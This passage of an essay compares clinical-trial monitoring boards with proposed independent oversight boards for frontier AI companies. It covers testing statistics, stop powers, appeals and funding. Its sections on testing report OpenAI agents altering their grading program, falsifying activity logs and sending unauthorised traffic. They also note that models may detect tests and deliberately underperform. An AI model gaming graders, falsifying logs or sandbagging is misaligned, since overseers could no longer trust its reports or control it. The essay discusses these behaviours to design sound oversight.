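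Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent team inside each company, with an employee's access and the power to stop three things:

- a training run above a stated size
- the release of a model above a stated level of capability
- the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment

The companies would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisors directly. A concern would go first to a named senior employee, then to the company's board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop work would not report to the chief executive. Three of the four authors disclose that they develop tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in companies keeping more of the records they recommend.

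| Design | When would it act? | Who could stop the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | Before a release | The ethics board, if a contract made its decisions binding |
| *Certified Safe* | Before, during and after training, and after release | A federal agency |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | At each stage of training and internal use | The project's board, or any technical worker for a short time |
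| Brundage and colleagues | Continuously | Nobody: auditors would only report |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | During training, internal use and release | A supervisor independent of the chief executive |

### Stanford's working version

Since 2020, Stanford University has run a small board of this general kind, the Ethics and Society Review, which considers the long-range effects that federal rules tell ethics review boards to leave out. Researchers who want a grant from the university's AI institute must describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines comments, the researchers revise their plans, and the institute releases the money only after the process is complete. If the panel still thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, it tells the funder.

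*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) explains that the review comes at the funding stage because researchers can still change their choice of data and models then. Academic conferences also ask about ethics, but only after the work is finished.

By November 2024 the panels had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), which funds the grants. The risk of bias came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. One team planned an algorithm to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and realised while filling in the form that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger precautions. The researchers consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the panel for help.

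Everyone who answered a survey about Stanford University's ethics and society review was willing to go through it again, according to the university's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. This is encouraging, given how many researchers resent ethics boards, but people who hope for more grants from the same institute have a reason to answer favorably. The published figures count the risks that came up but, like most research on ethics review boards, don't measure the harms that the review prevented.

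The grant money also gives Stanford leverage over researchers that it would not have over an AI company. The average proposal was worth about $420,000, and a company that pays for its own training runs does not need the grant. To enforce a review, someone else would have to be able to withhold something the company does need. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers and cloud computing providers could make outside supervision a condition of doing business.

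### How far does the comparison hold?

A company could create something like a control group during a gradual release. It could give a new model to a random tenth of its customers, leave the others on the old one, and compare how often each group received dangerous medical advice. This would work for common harms to users, but not if a customer used the new model to attack a hospital's computers, because the hospital's patients would belong to neither group. The company would also learn little about a disaster that might happen only once.

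Trials also have an outcome that everyone agrees matters, such as death. AI tests mostly measure substitutes for the harm itself, such as whether a model can answer difficult questions about viruses. Medicine uses substitutes too, and Carpenter and Ezell note that most new drugs in some fields are approved because they improve a measurement such as tumour growth, which doctors can observe sooner than deaths. CAST showed that such measurements can mislead, because its drugs steadied patients' heartbeats but raised deaths. A good score on an AI safety test deserves similar suspicion until someone shows that it predicts what happens in real use.

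An AI company could send a board new results every day, but the board often could not pool them because the company keeps changing its model. Results from March may describe a model that no longer exists in May. A trial's statistician can pool results from patients in the same arm because they all receive the same treatment.

The problem of repeated looks does carry over to AI safety testing. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the company makes a trivial change after each failure and retests, the model has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. A board would need to know how many times the company had run the test, as well as the final result.

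#### Why a clean record may prove little

If a model fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 tests with no failures, the failure rate could still be about 1%, because a model that fails once per 100 attempts would pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time. At that failure rate, a million similar customer requests a day would lead to about 10,000 failures a day.

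The same arithmetic applies to drug trials. If none of the 1,000 people taking the heart tablet develops liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. That rate may be acceptable for a drug that prevents many deaths, but a far lower one could be unacceptable for a model that might help cause an epidemic. To bring the upper limit down to one failure in a million, testers would need about three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use and be independent of one another, which 300 rewordings of one question would not be.

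An AI model may change its behaviour when it is being tested, a problem medical boards have never faced with drugs. Hastings-Woodhouse points to evidence that AI models can tell testing from real use, and warns that they may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Suppose a model recognised 270 of the 300 tests and behaved well only for that reason. Only the other 30 would show how it ordinarily behaves, and the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from about 1% to about 10%.

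Models can interfere with a test as well as recognise it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs before the company uncovered the full extent of the incident in July 2026. They recommend having a separate system record what agents do. This would protect the record, but it would not stop a model from behaving differently when it detects signs of a test. A board would also need to monitor models in real use and, where researchers know how, examine their internal workings.

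#### Stopping in time

When a trial stops, patients stop taking the drug and nobody new starts. A company can likewise switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are on other people's machines. Carpenter and Ezell add that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf, while a thief could copy and use an AI model its developer had decided not to release. The case for prior approval is therefore strongest before steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights.

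AI development also moves faster than drug development. Each phase of a drug's trials can last from months to several years, and the FDA can take up to 30 days to review the plan before trials begin. Training a frontier model typically takes several months, so a board that met once a quarter might miss most of it.

Even people inside the company can be slow to recognise a problem. OpenAI engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. CAST's board also lost time because hospitals were slow to report deaths. An AI board would need automatic alarms and somebody with the authority to stop work before the next meeting.

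Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each company to publish how long it took to build a model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. The researchers acknowledge that a check that takes longer than training is not necessarily a bad sign, but it is a concern if the company begins building the next model before anyone has dealt with the serious problems found in the last one.

### The cost of waiting

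Critics of ethics review boards could make much the same case against an AI board. If the board held back a useful model for two months, scientists could not use it to look for new drugs, and small companies could not use it to find flaws in their software. The board's members would also have an incentive to be too cautious, as ethics board members do, and delay can lead to deaths, as ISIS-2 illustrates.

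Competition is a further difficulty for AI. All companies that sell drugs in the United States face the same FDA, so a rival can't gain an advantage by skipping trials. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an AI company that stopped voluntarily could lose years of work without making the world any safer. They therefore propose that the binding stops take effect only once a set number of companies have signed up.

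The same problem exists between countries. *Certified Safe* would let approval slow developers only as far as the United States and its allies can keep their lead. Carpenter and Ezell offer a more hopeful precedent from drug regulation, where European rules were once looser than American ones but later became stricter, and American standards did not fall to match them. But they note that harm from AI can cross borders more easily than harm from a drug, so a few countries with weak rules could do more damage.

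A month of review is harder to justify when a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost $100 billion, and a month of review would halve that risk. The review is then worth $500 million on average, which justifies the delay if waiting costs society $300 million in lost benefits. If a rival's coming release means that review removes only a tenth of the risk, its value falls to $100 million and the delay does more harm than good.

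Consent is a reason for caution beyond this kind of calculation. People in a heart trial accept a risk after someone has explained it, often in the hope of a better treatment. If an AI agent attacks a hospital, the people there have not agreed to the risk, and no board could ask everyone who might be affected. Hans Jonas's argument that progress cannot justify wronging anyone is therefore more persuasive here than for willing patients waiting to join a trial.

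But people who would benefit from a new medicine have not agreed to a delay either, so consent cannot settle every case. The consent argument supports strict rules for risks of severe, irreversible harm to bystanders. It is a much weaker reason to hold back a model that sometimes writes bad code for customers who know it makes mistakes.

### Which powers should the board have?

Monitoring boards have achieved a lot with only the power to advise. But in CAST and the torcetrapib trial, where sponsors acted quickly, the boards had found a clear excess of deaths. Advice to an AI company would usually rest on weaker evidence, and no regulator comparable to those in medicine would back it. The power to order a stop would therefore be more valuable for AI than it is in medicine, but also easier to misuse.

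A binding power does not help if nobody uses it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023. The supervisor also needs protection from the company's lawyers, as the BRAIN trial showed. A contract with an AI company could require work to stay paused during any lawsuit.

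The voting rule matters almost as much as the board's power. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority before a project could pass each checkpoint. On a ten-member board, a seven-vote threshold would let four members block a model if the votes were needed to approve it, or keep it going if the votes were needed to stop it. Ethics review boards put the burden on the applicant, since even an abstention counts against a study. Putting the burden there is sensible for steps that nobody can undo, while a simple majority should be enough for the rest.

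#### Time limits

A time limit on reviews keeps a board from delaying a company indefinitely, but it can also force the board to decide too soon. In 1937, a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in the United States. Congress responded with a law that let the FDA keep unsafe new drugs off the market but gave it only 60 days to refuse one. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

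The rule for what happens when the board misses its review deadline is at least as important as the length of the review. If the company may then release the model, it has a reason to answer the board's questions slowly, but if it must keep waiting for a decision, the board has a reason to work slowly. One solution is to stop the clock whenever the board is waiting for information from the company.

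Emergency stops need different limits. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short stop that only an outside body could extend. This would let a supervisor act on a suspicion without holding up the company indefinitely. In CAST, such a pause would have protected the patients who started moricizine while the board waited for firmer evidence, though it would have disrupted the trial somewhat. Pausing an AI company's agents for a few days would usually be easier than pausing a trial, since no patient's treatment depends on them.

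#### Appeals

The few British appeals suggest that some refusals depend on who is on the committee. Reviewers of frontier AI would have less experience and less reliable evidence, so they would probably disagree at least as often, which is a good reason to allow appeals.

The appeal should go to different independent reviewers. Schuett and colleagues mention another option, in which a company's directors could overrule the ethics board if they reached the same voting majority. People with a financial or legal duty to the company would then make the final decision, whereas American hospital officials cannot overrule an ethics board's refusal. The model should also stay on hold during the appeal, or the company could release it before the second panel met.

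#### One board or several

A single board could serve several AI companies, which Schuett and colleagues think would build up more expertise and spread the board's costs. Sharing a board would also prevent a company from looking for the most lenient reviewer, which is a danger when reviewers compete for fees and some are as careless as Coast IRB.

Central review seems to have saved time in the INVESTED flu vaccine trial, but not in the European brain injury project when hospitals added their own extensive reviews. A shared AI board would likewise save time only if companies and governments did not repeat its work.

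If every company shared one board, its blind spots would affect them all at once. Brundage and colleagues prefer several auditors, with standard contracts to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one and a separate body to supervise the auditors. That body would have to check auditors far more often than American regulators inspect ethics review boards.

Shared funding would help under either arrangement. Who appoints a board also matters. The monitoring board in the AstraZeneca trial could complain to the government agency that had appointed it, and the public learned of the problem within a day. In the LIGHT trial, where the sponsor was in charge, that took more than two months. Under the plan from Rosenbacke and colleagues, no contributor could provide more than 20% of the budget of the body that would run the fund. The fund would therefore need at least five contributors,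 so some of the money would probably have to come from investors or smaller developers. Several AI companies could still pressure the fund by threatening to leave together.

#### Publishing overrides

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company that goes ahead despite a warning should publish the reason and the name of the person who made the decision. They also want the supervisor's decisions not to act to be recorded. The evidence could stay confidential, since a detailed account of a model's weakness might help an attacker. The name of the employee who raised the concern would also stay private.

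Naming people may lead those who expect public blame to choose whatever is easiest to defend, much as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge whether the person considered the warning properly, not whether the decision turned out well. They also warn against scoring supervisors by their number of stops, because a supervisor who rarely stops anything may be negligent or may be overseeing a careful company.

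Medicine has only a partial, voluntary version of this rule, under which a sponsor that rejects its monitoring board's advice tells regulators and ethics review boards but not the public. As a result, nobody knows how often sponsors overrule their boards or how many patients are harmed when they do.
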